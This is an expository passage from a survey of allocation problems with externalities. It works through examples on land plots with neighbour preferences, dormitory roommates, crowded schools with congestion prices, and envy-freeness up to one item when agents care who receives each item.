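The proof uses a central plot that borders all the others, which don't border each other. The buyers are split into pairs of friends. At first nobody values any plot for itself, so only the pair that includes the owner of the central plot benefits, and welfare is always $2\varphi$. With $n$ buyers there are $n/2$ pairs, so at least one pair has a probability of at most $2/n$ of getting the central plot.

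Suppose one member of that pair values the central plot at 1. The best welfare is then $1 + 2\varphi$. But the procedure can't give her pair the plot more often than before. If it did, she would have had a reason to claim she valued the plot even when she didn't, so that she could live next to her friend. Expected welfare is therefore at most $2\varphi + 2/n$. If friendships were worth nothing, someone who didn't value the central plot would have no reason to ask for it, so the village could trust any request for it.

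### When people can refuse a plot

In Elkind and Tsang's model everyone has to take a plot, even a buyer who would rather stay in his old home than live beside the rubbish dump. Aziz (2021), in *Individually Rational Land and Neighbor Allocation*, lets people go without a plot, which gives them a utility of 0. A procedure is *individually rational* if nobody gets less than that. Aziz proved that no procedure can be individually rational, Pareto optimal and strategyproof.

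An example with two friends and two adjacent plots shows this. Suppose Yael and Zev each value the sunny plot at 2, the shady plot at 1 and having the other as a neighbour at 3. Any Pareto optimal assignment gives each of them a plot, so one of them, say Zev, gets the shady plot and a utility of 4, while Yael gets 5.

Zev can now claim that the shady plot is unacceptable, and an individually rational procedure then can't give it to him. If he got no plot, Yael's utility would be at most 2, and both would prefer Zev to have the sunny plot and Yael the shady one. A Pareto optimal procedure must therefore choose that assignment, and the lie raises Zev's utility from 4 to 5. Tossing a coin for the sunny plot doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since each would expect a utility of 4.5 from the toss and could get 5 for certain by lying.

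Zev gains only because Yael would rather take a worse plot than lose him as a neighbour. If she didn't care about him, she would keep the sunny plot, and leaving him with nothing would be Pareto optimal. Egocentric preferences, under which top trading cycles work so well, rule out a preference like Yael's.

Aziz's own proof uses five people and five plots, only two of which are adjacent. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all value one isolated plot at 1, the better adjacent plot at 0.3 and the worse one at 0.1. Each values one of the other two as a neighbour at 1 and the other at 0.2. Persons 4 and 5 have no preferences among plots or neighbours.

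Suppose person 3 gets the good isolated plot, and person 2 gets the worse adjacent plot next to person 1, whose company she values at 0.2. Person 2's utility is 0.3. If she then reports that this plot is unacceptable, every possible response fails.

- If she gets the good isolated plot, her utility is 1, so the lie pays.
- If she gets the better adjacent plot, Pareto optimality requires that person 1 or 3 live next to her. Her utility is at least 0.5, so the lie pays again.
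- If persons 1 and 3 get the adjacent plots, Pareto optimality requires that she get the good isolated plot, and the lie pays.
- Otherwise, one of persons 1 and 3 has the good isolated plot and the other has the better adjacent plot. If the latter moved over to the worse plot and person 2 took the better one, person 2 would gain and nobody would lose, so the assignment isn't Pareto optimal.

Aziz treats all other Pareto optimal outcomes as copies of the initial one. But the argument doesn't cover the case where persons 1 and 2 trade places, so that person 2 has 0.5 and person 1 has 1.1. The theorem is still true, as Yael and Zev show.

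A second theorem covers people who can refuse neighbours but not plots. Aziz considers two men, two women and four separate pairs of adjacent plots. All the plots are equally good, and nobody will live next to someone of the same sex. Choosing neighbours is then the same as arranging marriages, for which José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà had proved a similar impossibility result in 1994.

In the marriage problem, suppose Carl prefers Amal to Bina, and Doron prefers Bina to Amal. Amal prefers Doron, and Bina prefers Carl. A Pareto optimal procedure has to give either both men or both women their first choice. Suppose it favours the men, so that Amal is matched with Carl.

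Amal can claim that Carl is unacceptable. If the procedure then gives both women their first choice, she gains by lying. The only other option is to keep Bina with Doron and leave Amal and Carl on their own. But then Bina can gain by refusing Doron, because the only Pareto optimal outcome left gives both women their first choice. If the procedure favours the women more, the men can lie in the same way.

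Any two of the three properties are compatible.

| Properties | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Individually rational and Pareto optimal | Start with nobody having a plot, and make changes that help someone and hurt nobody until there are none left |
| Individually rational and strategyproof | Give nobody a plot |
| Pareto optimal and strategyproof | Let the first person narrow down all possible assignments to her favourites, the second narrow down those, and so on |

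The last procedure has the same flaw as choose-adjacent. The first person's favourite assignments all put her friend next to her, even if he would refuse the only plot there. The procedure can also be impractical, because finding any Pareto optimal assignment is NP-hard when people can like several possible neighbours, even if the plots come in separate pairs.

### Neighbours of the same group

A planner may not want to satisfy everyone's wishes about neighbours. According to *Diversity Constraints in Public Housing Allocation* (2017), public housing makes up over 80% of Singapore's residential property, and the state limits the share of each housing project that any ethnic group can own. In *Sequential and Swap Mechanisms for Public Housing Allocation*, Gross-Humbert, Benabbou and colleagues (2021) ask what happens under such quotas if people prefer to live near their own group.

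In their model, flats belong to separate blocks and people belong to $k$ groups. Person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i(\pi) = v_i(\pi(i)) + \varphi \cdot (\text{share of her block that belongs to her group}),$$

with $v_i$ and $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. Here $\varphi$ measures how much people care about their neighbours compared with their flats. Social welfare in this model counts segregation as a benefit, and only the quotas limit it.

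Singapore's procedure, in simplified form, is a serial dictatorship in which people can choose only flats that their group's quota allows. This can leave a flat empty and a person without one. Suppose two blocks have two flats each, and there are two groups of two people. The first block can take at most one person from each group, and the second has no effective limit. If the first two people to choose are from the same group, they may both take flats in the second block. The third person then takes a flat in the first block, and the fourth cannot take the last flat because the third has filled their group's quota there.

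The result may also be unstable, meaning that two people would both gain from a swap that the quotas allow. Gross-Humbert and colleagues proved that if the state starts from an assignment that fills every flat and lets people swap, the process always ends at a stable assignment. Unlike the six people in the circle, any two members of a group value each other equally as neighbours. Swaps can lower total welfare, though, because someone who moves to a better flat leaves behind neighbours who wanted her there. If people care about both flats and neighbours, even the best stable assignment may have lower welfare than the best assignment overall.

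For a fixed number of groups and $\varphi > 0$, the best possible welfare is at most

$$\frac{1+\varphi}{\varphi}\,k$$

times the welfare after swapping. With three groups and $\varphi = 0.5$, this is a factor of 9. In fact, any assignment that fills every flat meets this bound. Nobody's utility can exceed $1 + \varphi$. If a block is split evenly, everyone in it has a share of $1/k$ from her own group, and any other split gives a higher average, so average utility is at least $\varphi/k$. Gross-Humbert and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight for stable assignments, so in the worst case, letting people swap guarantees no more welfare than filling the flats at random within the quotas.

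## 2012 to 2026: sharing one room, one item or one place

A flat in Singapore goes to one household, and the peer effects come from the other households in the block. In other problems, several people share one item, such as a shift, a dormitory room or a place at a school, which makes them each other's peers. The planner then has to form the groups and choose an item for each at the same time.

### Groups of any size

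The simplest case has no limit on how many people can share an item. Etesami (2021), in *Maximizing Social Welfare Subject to Network Externalities*, gives the examples of friends who benefit from using the same kind of phone and drivers who slow each other down on the same road. Each agent receives at most one item. If agents $j$ and $k$ both receive item $i$, then $k$ changes $j$'s utility by a weight $a^i_{jk}$, while $a^i_{jj} \ge 0$ is what the item is worth to $j$ herself. If $S_i$ is the group that receives item $i$, social welfare is

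$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in S_i} \sum_{k \in S_i} a^i_{jk}.$$

The weights depend on the item, so if the items are shifts, a nurse can value a friend's company more at night than in the morning.

If nobody minds sharing an item, no weight is negative. A computer can then find the best assignment quickly when there are only two items, but the problem is NP-hard with three or more. In one example, there are three nurses and three shifts, and each nurse also gains 1 from every colleague on her shift.

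| Nurse | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bea | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cass | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Any two of the three nurses have one shift they both like, but no shift suits all three. The best roster puts two nurses on a shift they both like and the third on one she likes, for a total of 15 + 2 = 17. Putting all three on the same shift gives 10 + 6 = 16.

Etesami's method starts with a relaxation that lets people split themselves between items. Let $x_{ji}$ be agent $j$'s share of item $i$, with shares adding up to at most 1. When every share is 0 or 1, the product $x_{ji}x_{ki}$ equals the smaller of $x_{ji}$ and $x_{ki}$, so the method replaces the product with the smaller share. That makes the problem a linear program, as in rostering. In the example, each nurse spends half her time on each shift she likes. Their own values still add up to 15, and each pair has half a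 shift in common, which adds 3 × ½ × 2 = 3. The total of 18 is an upper limit on the value of any real roster.

The second step, called rounding, turns the shares into a real roster. The computer randomly picks a shift and a threshold between 0 and 1. It gives that shift to every nurse who has no shift yet and whose share of it is at least the threshold. It repeats this until every nurse has a shift. In the example, a threshold above ½ has no effect, and the first one below ½ gives a shift to two nurses who both like it. The third nurse later gets one of the shifts she likes. The resulting roster is always worth 17, and no roster can be worth more than 18.

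Using the same threshold for everyone keeps friends together. If two friends each have a tenth of each of ten shifts, drawing their shifts separately would put them on the same shift only one time in ten. With a common threshold, they always get the same shift.

In general, if there are $m$ items and neither agent $j$ nor agent $k$ has one yet, the chance that both get item $i$ in the next round is $\min(x_{ji}, x_{ki})/m$. The chance that at least one of them gets an item in that round is at most $2/m$, because each agent's shares add up to at most 1. So when the first of them gets an item, the chance that they get item $i$ together is at least $\min(x_{ji}, x_{ki})/2$. The expected value from each pair being together is therefore at least half its value in the relaxation. A similar calculation shows that the expected value agents get from the items themselves is no lower than in the relaxation.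 Expected welfare is therefore at least half of the best possible.

Etesami notes that a version of the method without randomness matches an algorithm that Bart de Keijzer and Guido Schäfer published in 2012. The newer analysis also covers people whose enjoyment grows faster than the amount of company. If enjoyment grows with the square of that amount, for example, the method guarantees a third of the best possible welfare. Anand Bhalgat, Sreenivas Gollapudi and Kamesh Munagala studied such cases in 2012, but their guarantee shrank exponentially as the power rose.

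When sharing makes agents worse off, a common threshold works badly because it groups them together. In this case, adding an agent to a group does less good the larger the group already is. A known algorithm for problems with this property finds suitable shares. Each agent then draws an item independently, using her shares as probabilities. Expected welfare is at least $1/e$, about 37%, of the best possible.

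That guarantee requires total welfare to be nonnegative in every assignment. This is true if, for example, nobody's companions can make her worse off than having no item. Although Etesami argues that the assumption is harmless, because a planner can always get a total of zero by giving nobody anything, it excludes much harder problems. Suppose everyone values a single item at 1, and two enemies who share it each lose 1. The best assignment gives the item to the largest possible group without enemies. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the size of that group. Similarly, when some of the $n$ agents like each other's company and others dislike it, no fast method can guarantee much more than $1/n$ of the best welfare.

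### When places are limited

The rounding step can assign any number of nurses to a shift, but a real shift needs a certain number. Etesami leaves such limits to future work.

Limits on the size of each shift change the problem a great deal. Without them, if all shifts are equally good and no nurse dislikes working with another, the best roster puts everyone on the same shift. If there are two shifts and each needs exactly half the nurses, the planner has to divide a network of friends into equal halves while separating as few pairs of friends as possible, which is NP-hard.

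The problem is easier when each room holds two people. If all the rooms are equally good, finding the best pairs is an ordinary matching problem. It becomes NP-hard when people also have preferences among rooms, but *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities* describes a 2016 method by Pak Chan and colleagues that always achieves at least two thirds of the best possible welfare.

The method first pairs people up to maximise the value of their company, ignoring the rooms. Separately, it puts two people in each room to maximise the value of the rooms, ignoring company. It then draws a line from each person to her partner in the first solution and to her room in the second. Every person and every room has two lines, so the lines form closed loops that run person, person, room, person, person, room and so on. Erasing every third line cuts a loop into pieces with two people and one room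 each, and those people get that room. There are three ways to do this, depending on which line is erased first, and the best of them removes at most a third of the loop's value. Together, the two full solutions are worth at least as much as the best possible assignment, so what remains is worth at least two thirds of that assignment's value. Keeping the better of two such solutions, as Elkind and Tsang did for plots of land, guarantees only half.

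### Envying both the room and the roommates

A student may envy someone with a better room and better roommates even when total welfare is high. Gan, Li and Li had shown that even deciding whether an assignment without swap envy exists is NP-hard. In the 2023 version of their work, *Your College Dorm and Dormmates*, they therefore look for a weaker standard that can be met more often.

They keep the value of a student's room, $v_i(\pi)$, separate from the value of her roommates, $e_i(\pi)$. Student $i$ *Pareto-envies* student $j$ if changing places with $j$ would improve both:

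$$v_i(\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}) > v_i(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad e_i(\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}) > e_i(\pi).$$

An assignment is *Pareto envy-free* if nobody Pareto-envies anyone. The definition doesn't require adding the two values together, so it makes sense even for students who can't say how much rent a friendship is worth.

Gan and colleagues mostly studied dormitories in which all rooms have the same number of beds and any two students either are friends or aren't. They proved that if every room has two beds, a Pareto envy-free assignment always exists and a computer can find one quickly.

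In a two-bed room, a student who rooms with a friend can't have better company. A student who doesn't room with a friend Pareto-envies somebody only if one of her friends has a better room than she does, because she could then swap with that friend's roommate. The algorithm therefore puts as many friends together as possible and tries to give the remaining students better rooms than their friends have.

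Suppose eight students are to share four rooms. The rankings of Ella, Gina, Hal and Ike won't matter.

| Student | Friends | Rooms, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ella | Garden, Tower, Street, Basement |
| Cyrus | Ella | Garden, Street, Tower, Basement |
| Dev | Ella | Tower, Garden, Street, Basement |
| Fay | Ella, Gina, Hal | Tower, Garden, Street, Basement |
| Ella | Ben, Cyrus, Dev, Fay | |
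| Gina | Fay, Hal | |
| Hal | Fay, Gina | |
| Ike | none | |

At most two rooms can hold a pair of friends, because Ben, Cyrus and Dev have no friend but Ella. A theorem named after Tibor Gallai and Jack Edmonds identifies people like her, whom I'll call connectors, in any network. Removing the connectors splits the network into separate groups. Everyone can pair off with a friend in a group with an even number of students, and all but one can in a group with an odd number. Here, removing Ella leaves the trio of Fay, Gina and Hal, and four students on their own.

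1. The algorithm pairs Gina with Hal, which leaves Fay over. It gives them the Basement because that is the room Fay likes least.
2. Ella and five leftover students now need three rooms. With more leftover students than rooms, at least two must have the same favourite. Ben and Cyrus both like the Garden best, so they share it. They aren't friends, but Ella can no longer get a room that either of them likes better.
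3. Ella, Dev, Fay and Ike remain, with the Tower and the Street room. Ella can live with Dev or Fay, and one of the two will miss out. The algorithm pairs her with Dev and gives them the Street room, which Fay likes less than the Tower.
4. Fay and Ike share the Tower.

If Ella and Dev had the Tower instead, Fay would Pareto-envy Dev.

Larger dormitories can have many connectors. After pairing students within groups, the algorithm repeatedly applies the first rule in this table that fits. A leftover student counts as a friend of a set of connectors if she is friends with at least one of them.

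| Situation | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| Two leftover students have no friends among the remaining connectors | Puts them together in any room |
| Some set of connectors has exactly as many leftover friends as members | Pairs each connector with a friend, in any rooms |
| Some set has one more leftover friend than members | Pairs each connector with a friend, and gives them the rooms that the remaining friend likes least |
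| Every set has at least two more | Finds two leftover students with the same favourite room and puts them in it |

The pairings in the second and third rows are possible by Hall's theorem, under which each member of one group can have a different partner in a second group if every subset of the first group has at least as many possible partners as members. The Gallai-Edmonds theorem guarantees that this condition holds at the start, and Gan and colleagues show that each of the four steps preserves it. In the last row, leftover students outnumber connectors by at least two. Since two people share each room, leftover students also outnumber rooms, as in the second step of the example.

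### Three beds, and students without friends

The result fails once rooms have three beds. Suppose nine students all rank three rooms in the same order. Eight of them form four pairs of friends, and the ninth has no friends.

If the best room held only one member of a pair, her friend would Pareto-envy the other two students there. So the best room must hold a pair and the friendless student. That leaves three pairs for two rooms with three beds each, so one pair must split up. The member of that pair in the worst room then Pareto-envies her friend's roommates in the second room.

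Deciding whether a Pareto envy-free assignment exists is NP-complete if rooms can have different numbers of beds. Gan and colleagues left open whether it is also NP-complete when all rooms are the same size.

Pareto envy-freeness is a weak standard even where it can be met. Ike has no friends, so no swap can improve his company, and the standard would allow any room for him. It would also allow any company for someone who finds all rooms equally good. A stricter version would count envy if a swap improved either the room or the company and didn't make the other worse. But this version can't be met with two identical two-bed rooms and four students, three of whom are friends with each other. One of the three has to live with the fourth student and would rather swap with either friend.

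Gan and colleagues also found that, in two-bed rooms, the standard guarantees a student who is friends with at least half of all the students either a friend for a roommate or a room she likes at least as much as half of the rooms. This guarantee does not cover students with fewer friends.

Full freedom from swap envy guarantees much more, when it is possible. Suppose every room has $c \ge 2$ beds and that $e_{i\ell} \ge 0$ is what $i$ gains from living with $\ell$. If $i$ considers swapping with each person in room $r$ in turn, she leaves out a different one of its occupants each time. On average she would get the room and a fraction $(c-1)/c$ of what its occupants are worth to her, so without envy

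$$U_i(\pi) \ \ge\ v_i(r) + \frac{c-1}{c}\sum_{\ell \text{ in } r} e_{i\ell}.$$

This also holds for her own room. Averaging over all rooms shows that she gets at least $1 - 1/n$ of what she could expect from a random assignment of the $n$ students.

This guarantee no longer holds if one room is a single. In an example from the earlier version by Gan and colleagues, four students are assigned to a single and a triple, and one student cares only about living with her friend. If he gets the single, she envies nobody, because swapping with him would leave her alone there. Her utility is then zero, although a random assignment would put the two together half the time.

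### Who has to agree to a swap

A student who envies another can't move unless somebody else agrees. Chan and colleagues call an assignment to two-bed rooms *2-person stable* if it is exchange-stable, meaning that no two students would both gain by swapping places. They proved that deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, even if all rooms are equally good. They also defined *4-person stability*, which only rules out swaps that would benefit the two students who move and both of their roommates. Such a swap doesn't affect anyone outside the two rooms, so every Pareto optimal assignment is 4-person stable, and a 4-person stable assignment therefore always exists.

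The difference matters if students just start trading. In an example from *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities* (2025), four students share two equally good rooms and value each other as follows.

| | Joe | Kay | Liz | Moe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe's value for | – | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Kay's value for | 10 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Liz's value for | 6 | 10 | – | 3 |
| Moe's value for | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |

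If Joe lives with Kay and Liz lives with Moe, then Joe and Liz swap, and each goes from 3 to 10. Kay and Moe now have the roommates they like least, so they swap too, which restores the original pairs. A version of top trading cycles in which everybody points at the person she would most like to replace repeats these swaps forever. It never reaches the pairing of Joe with Liz and Kay with Moe, which is 2-person stable. Everyone gets 6 in that pairing, and any swap that helps one of the two people swapping hurts the other.

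The trading does end if a student can take someone's place only when the roommate there does not prefer the person leaving. With some further changes, it ends at a 4-person stable assignment. But the result may not be Pareto optimal, and students can gain by lying about their preferences.

Serial dictatorship does better on both counts. The first student in the queue chooses a room and a roommate, both leave, and the next remaining student does the same. This is strategyproof and 4-person stable, and it is Pareto optimal if there are no ties. As in the choose-adjacent procedure for plots, the chosen roommate has no say. With $n$ rooms, as many as $n^2 - n$ pairs of students may want to swap afterwards, which is half of all pairs in different rooms. A 2-person stable assignment has no such pairs, but no strategyproof procedure always finds one when one exists.

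If any two students value each other equally, Bodine-Baron and colleagues' argument about university houses shows that swapping must end. The 2025 paper shows that it ends quickly if every room and every roommate is worth either 0 or 1. Both students who swap gain at least 1. A better room can account for at most 1, so each likes her new roommate at least as much as her old one. Because roommates value each other equally, the two who don't move can't lose in total either. Every swap raises total welfare by at least 2, and welfare can't exceed 4 per room, so the number of swaps is at most twice the number of rooms.

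### When only the number of neighbours matters

All these difficulties come from caring about particular people. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences*, study people who care only how many others are nearby. In their example, a university department moves into an old factory with oddly arranged offices. The new colleagues don't know each other, but each has a view on how many neighbours would be comfortable. Each agent gets one position on a map, and her utility can depend in any way on how many adjacent positions are occupied. Neighbourhoods on the map can overlap, unlike the posts studied by Bogomolnaia and Moulin.

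Swapping always leads to a stable assignment here, whatever the map and the preferences. When two people swap, the same offices stay occupied, so nobody else's number of neighbours changes. Nobody loses from a swap, and with $n$ people each person's utility can rise at most $n-1$ times, so there can't be more than about $n^2$ swaps.

Envy is harder to avoid. Suppose three people get three offices in a row and all want two neighbours. Only the middle office has two, so the other two people envy whoever is in it. Deligkas and colleagues proved that deciding whether an envy-free assignment exists is NP-complete. This is true even if each person is either satisfied or not, and also if everyone always wants more neighbours. To see why the second case is hard, suppose one person's office is next to all the other occupied ones. Anybody with fewer neighbours envies her, so an assignment can be envy-free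 only if every occupied office is next to every other. Finding a large set of offices like that is a well-known NP-hard problem.

If the building is large enough, there is always an assignment in which nobody gains by swapping. By a theorem in Ramsey theory, any map with at least $4^n$ positions contains $n$ that are all adjacent to each other or $n$ of which no two are adjacent. If the planner puts all $n$ people in those positions, they have the same number of neighbours and no swap makes a difference. For a fixed, small number of people, a computer can therefore quickly determine whether such an assignment exists, since it only needs to check every assignment on smaller maps.

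People can move into empty offices without anyone's agreement, so the moving may never end. Suppose two people have five offices in a row, and one wants a neighbour while the other wants none. The second will keep moving away and the first will keep following. Moving does end if everyone likes having more neighbours, since each move then increases the number of adjacent pairs of occupied offices, and it also ends if everyone likes having fewer. With arbitrary preferences, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an assignment that nobody wants to leave for an empty office. Maximising welfare is also NP-hard, even though swapping is simple when people don't care who their neighbours are.

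### Crowded schools

Schools fill up in a similar way, but each usually has many places and doesn't admit everyone on equal terms. In *Crowding in School Choice*, Phan, Tierney and Zhou (2024) point out that parents care about crowding but current procedures for assigning students ignore it. Their motivating example is the school system of Wake County, North Carolina, according to the blog post *Crowding in School Choice, By William Phan, Ryan Tierney, and Yu Zhou* (2024).

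A school's spending per student and teacher-student ratio depend on how many students the procedure sends there, and families can't express this in a fixed ranking of schools. Suppose 500 children must go to either North or South. Every family values North at 10 and South at 7, minus 1 for every 100 children enrolled at the school. At equal sizes everyone prefers North, so all families might rank it first. If North has 500 places, they all get in, and each gets 10 − 5 = 5. With 400 children at North and 100 at South, every family would get 6.

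Phan and colleagues call their solution a *rationing crowding equilibrium*. Families judge each school by the crowding that the assignment produces. The assignment must also respect priorities, such as those a school might give to siblings, so a student may prefer another school only if the students there have priority over her. The split of 400 and 100 meets this condition under any priorities, because all families are equally well off.

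Phan and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Their proof, outlined in the online appendix, starts from a larger set of fair assignments, which is easily shown to contain at least one, and then finds equilibria along the upper limit of the welfare that these assignments give students. One equilibrium is at least as good for every student as any other, and a procedure that selects it is strategyproof. Several classic results about school choice without crowding have counterparts when schools can be crowded.

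This kind of fairness doesn't maximise total welfare. In the example, putting 325 children at North and 175 at South gives the highest total, 3,112.5, compared with 3,000 for the equal outcome. But each family at North then gets 6.75 and each family at South only 5.25, so everyone at South would want to move.

A planner who can charge for places can use prices to sustain the better split. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, prove this for a very large population whose members can value each outcome differently. Their examples include charging stations for electric cars and landing sites for small aircraft. The price of an item equals the total harm that one more user does to the others. An extra child at North lowers the value of a place there by about 0.01 for each of the other 325, so the price is 3.25. The same calculation gives a price of 1.75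 at South. After paying, every family is left with 3.5 and has no reason to move.

Prices failed for the factories because each plant's gain from moving depended on where particular trading partners were. When people care only about how many others share their item, every newcomer does the same harm, so one price per item can cover that harm.

A firm limit on places adds a second part to the price. If North has only 300 places, the best split is 300 families at North and 200 at South, which gives each family 7 at North and 5 at South before they pay. The crowding charges are then 3 at North and 2 at South, and North must charge 1 more so that families at South don't want its places.

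## 2021 to 2024: envy-freeness up to one item, and its limits

Siblings who divide an inheritance often can't pay each other, and each receives several items instead of one place. The maximin share relaxes proportionality for such cases. Aziz and colleagues instead relaxed envy-freeness, for agents with additive externalities.

### Envy up to one item without externalities

Suppose a woman and her brother inherit a car, a bicycle and a lamp, which she values at 10, 4 and 1. If she gets the bicycle and he gets the rest, she envies him, because his items are worth 11 to her and hers only 4. An assignment is *envy-free up to one item*, or EF1, if whenever one person envies another, removing some item from the envied bundle would end the envy. This assignment passes for her, because without the car her brother has only the lamp. *Envy-freeness up to any item*, or EFX, requires that the envy end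 no matter which item is removed. The assignment fails this test, because without the lamp her brother still has the car, which she values more than the bicycle. If she got both the bicycle and the lamp, she would still envy her brother, but the assignment would pass both tests for her because the car would be his only item.

When agents care only about their own items and values are additive, taking turns to pick a favourite remaining item always gives an EF1 assignment. I value each of my picks at least as much as your next one, so even if you pick first, I don't envy you once we disregard your first pick.

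EFX is much harder to guarantee. Ioannis Caragiannis, who proposed it with five colleagues in 2016, calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved that an EFX assignment always exists for three agents with additive values. The question is open for four or more such agents, though *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) lists some settled cases, such as four agents with at most nine goods.

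An EFX allocation may not exist if values need not be additive. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, give a counterexample with three agents and eight goods. The goods have overlapping uses, so a good adds less to a bundle that already serves the same uses. EFX can also fail for chores with additive costs. Akrami and colleagues report a proof of this for any number of agents from four up, and *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) lists the case of three agents as open.

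### Disregarding an item can make envy worse

With externalities, even the wording of these standards has to change. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, two agents, here called Vera and Otto, divide items a, b and c. Each cell of the table gives the value if Vera has the item, then the value if Otto has it.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's values | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Otto's values | 1 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |

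Suppose Vera gets a and b, and Otto gets c. Otto's utility is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and swapping bundles would give him 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, so he envies Vera by 3. If we disregard b, he has 3 and would have 7 after a swap, so his envy rises to 4. It rises because Otto prefers Vera to have b, which made him less keen to swap. A rule requiring envy to end when any one item is disregarded would therefore make no sense here.

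The repair is easiest to see with the difference

$$\Delta_{ij}(x) = V_i(i, x) - V_i(j, x),$$

which is what agent $i$ gains if she has item $x$ instead of agent $j$. For a bundle, add up the differences of its items. Agent $i$ then envies $j$ by

$$\Delta_{ij}(\pi_j) - \Delta_{ij}(\pi_i)$$

whenever this is positive. Otto's differences are 3 for a and −1 for both b and c, so his envy is (3 − 1) − (−1) = 3.

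An item contributes to this envy if $j$ has it and $i$ would rather have it herself, or if $i$ has it and would rather $j$ had it. Ignoring a contributing item lowers the envy by the size of its difference, $|\Delta_{ij}(x)|$, while ignoring any other item leaves the envy unchanged or raises it.

Aziz and colleagues call an assignment EF1 if, whenever one agent envies another, disregarding one item from anyone's bundle can end that envy. EFX requires that disregarding any item that lowers the envy ends it. EF1 limits the envy to the largest difference that a single item contributes to it, and EFX limits it to the smallest. Both definitions match the usual ones when there are no externalities.

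Otto's envy of 3 comes from a (size 3) and c (size 1). The assignment is EF1, because disregarding a ends his envy and Vera has none. It isn't EFX, because disregarding c leaves an envy of 2.

The same item can add to envy in one comparison and reduce it in another. A student might prefer that her roommate have the kettle, since she can use it without cleaning it, but would rather have it herself than see a stranger get it.

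### Dividing the items against a copy of oneself

Aziz and colleagues proved that an EFX assignment always exists for two agents. One agent divides the items into two bundles as if sharing them with a copy of herself, and the other then chooses a bundle.

The divider assigns the items in order of the size of their differences, largest first. At each step, the copy that is behind takes the next item if the item's difference is positive and gives it to the other copy if the difference is negative.

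Suppose Vera divides. Her differences for a, b and c are 2, −1 and 1. One copy of Vera takes a and leads by 2. The other copy gives b to the first, which cuts the lead to 1, and then takes c, which makes them level. The bundles are {a, b} and {c}. Otto chooses {a, b}, for a utility of 8, and Vera has a utility of 5 with either bundle, so neither envies the other.

If Otto divides instead, one copy gets a and leads by 3, and the other declines both b and c, so one bundle contains everything and the other is empty. Vera takes the full bundle, for a utility of 6. Otto gets nothing, but his utility is also 6, compared with 5 when he held c. He would get 7 by swapping. His envy of 1 is within the EFX limit because only a contributes to it, and a has size 3.

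To see why this always works, consider the gap between the two copies before each new item.

- If the new item is smaller than the gap, the same copy stays behind by less than before. She chose where the item went, so it doesn't contribute to her envy, and the limit on her envy hasn't changed.
- If the new item is larger than the gap, the other copy falls behind, by at most the size of the new item. All earlier items are at least that large, so disregarding any item that contributes to her envy ends it.

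The assignment therefore satisfies EFX for the divider whichever bundle she ends up with. The chooser has no envy, since he took the bundle he preferred. Sorting the items takes most of the computing time, and finding an EF1 assignment doesn't require sorting.

This success depends largely on there being only one other agent, which reduces the problem to the one Mishra and colleagues studied. With three agents, each has two lists of differences, and even taking turns can fail. A firm might want to keep patents from one rival and licences from another. If it uses all its turns to take patents, the second rival can end up with so many licences that disregarding one makes little difference.

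### Three firms and a patent

Aziz and colleagues found a problem with three agents and seven items that has no EFX assignment. Suppose the agents are three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the items are six identical licences and one patent. Each cell lists how much a firm values an item when Alder, Birch or Cedar has it, in that order.

| | Each licence | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's values | 21 / 16 / 16 | 17 / 16 / 16 |
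| Birch's values | 16 / 21 / 16 | 16 / 24 / 0 |
| Cedar's values | 16 / 16 / 21 | 16 / 0 / 24 |

Each firm gains 5 from getting a licence that would otherwise go to either of the others. Alder gains only 1 from getting the patent. Birch and Cedar are rivals, so each gains 24 from getting the patent if it would otherwise go to the other, but only 8 if it would otherwise go to Alder. There are no chores, so EFX requires the envy to end no matter which one item in the envied bundle we disregard.

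**If Alder gets the patent** and at most one licence, its bundle is worth at most 6 to it. The other two firms share at least five licences, so one of them has at least three. Alder values that firm's licences at 10 or more even after we disregard one, so its envy remains. If Alder gets the patent and two or more licences, the other firms share at most four, so one of them has at most two, worth at most 10 to it. That firm envies Alder even after we disregard one of Alder's licences, because it values the patent and a remaining licence at 8 + 5 = 13.

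**If Birch gets the patent and no licences**, Alder and Cedar share all six. If they split them unevenly, one firm has at most two and the other at least four. Even when one licence is disregarded, the poorer firm has at most 10 against at least 15. If they get three each, Birch compares its patent with Alder's licences. The patent is worth only 8 in that comparison, while the two licences left after disregarding one are worth 10.

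If Birch gets the patent and at least one licence, we can disregard a licence, but Birch still has the patent, which is worth 24. Cedar needs five licences to match it, which leaves none for Alder. Alder then envies Cedar even if we disregard one of the five.

The same arguments apply with Birch and Cedar exchanged, so every assignment fails.

The problem arises because the patent has two values at once. If Birch and Cedar gained 8 from it in every comparison, an EFX assignment could give Birch the patent and one licence, Alder two licences and Cedar three. If they gained 24 in every comparison, an EFX assignment could give Birch the patent alone and the others three licences each. With the actual values, the first assignment is still EF1, because Cedar no longer envies Birch if we disregard the patent.

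Akrami and colleagues proved that without externalities, three agents with at most seven goods always have an EFX assignment, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse. With externalities, three agents with seven goods may have no EFX assignment, even when all values are additive.

### Three agents with values of 0 or 1

Aziz and colleagues also found that an EF1 assignment always exists for three agents when every value $V_i(j,x)$ is 0 or 1 and there are no chores. Every difference is then 0 or 1.

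The algorithm in their proof first hands out items that are easy to place. If an agent can take an item without anyone else minding, she gets it. If one agent doesn't mind who gets an item, the algorithm sets it aside for the other two. When there are three items with the same differences, each agent gets one. Further rules assign certain pairs and trios of different items without causing envy.

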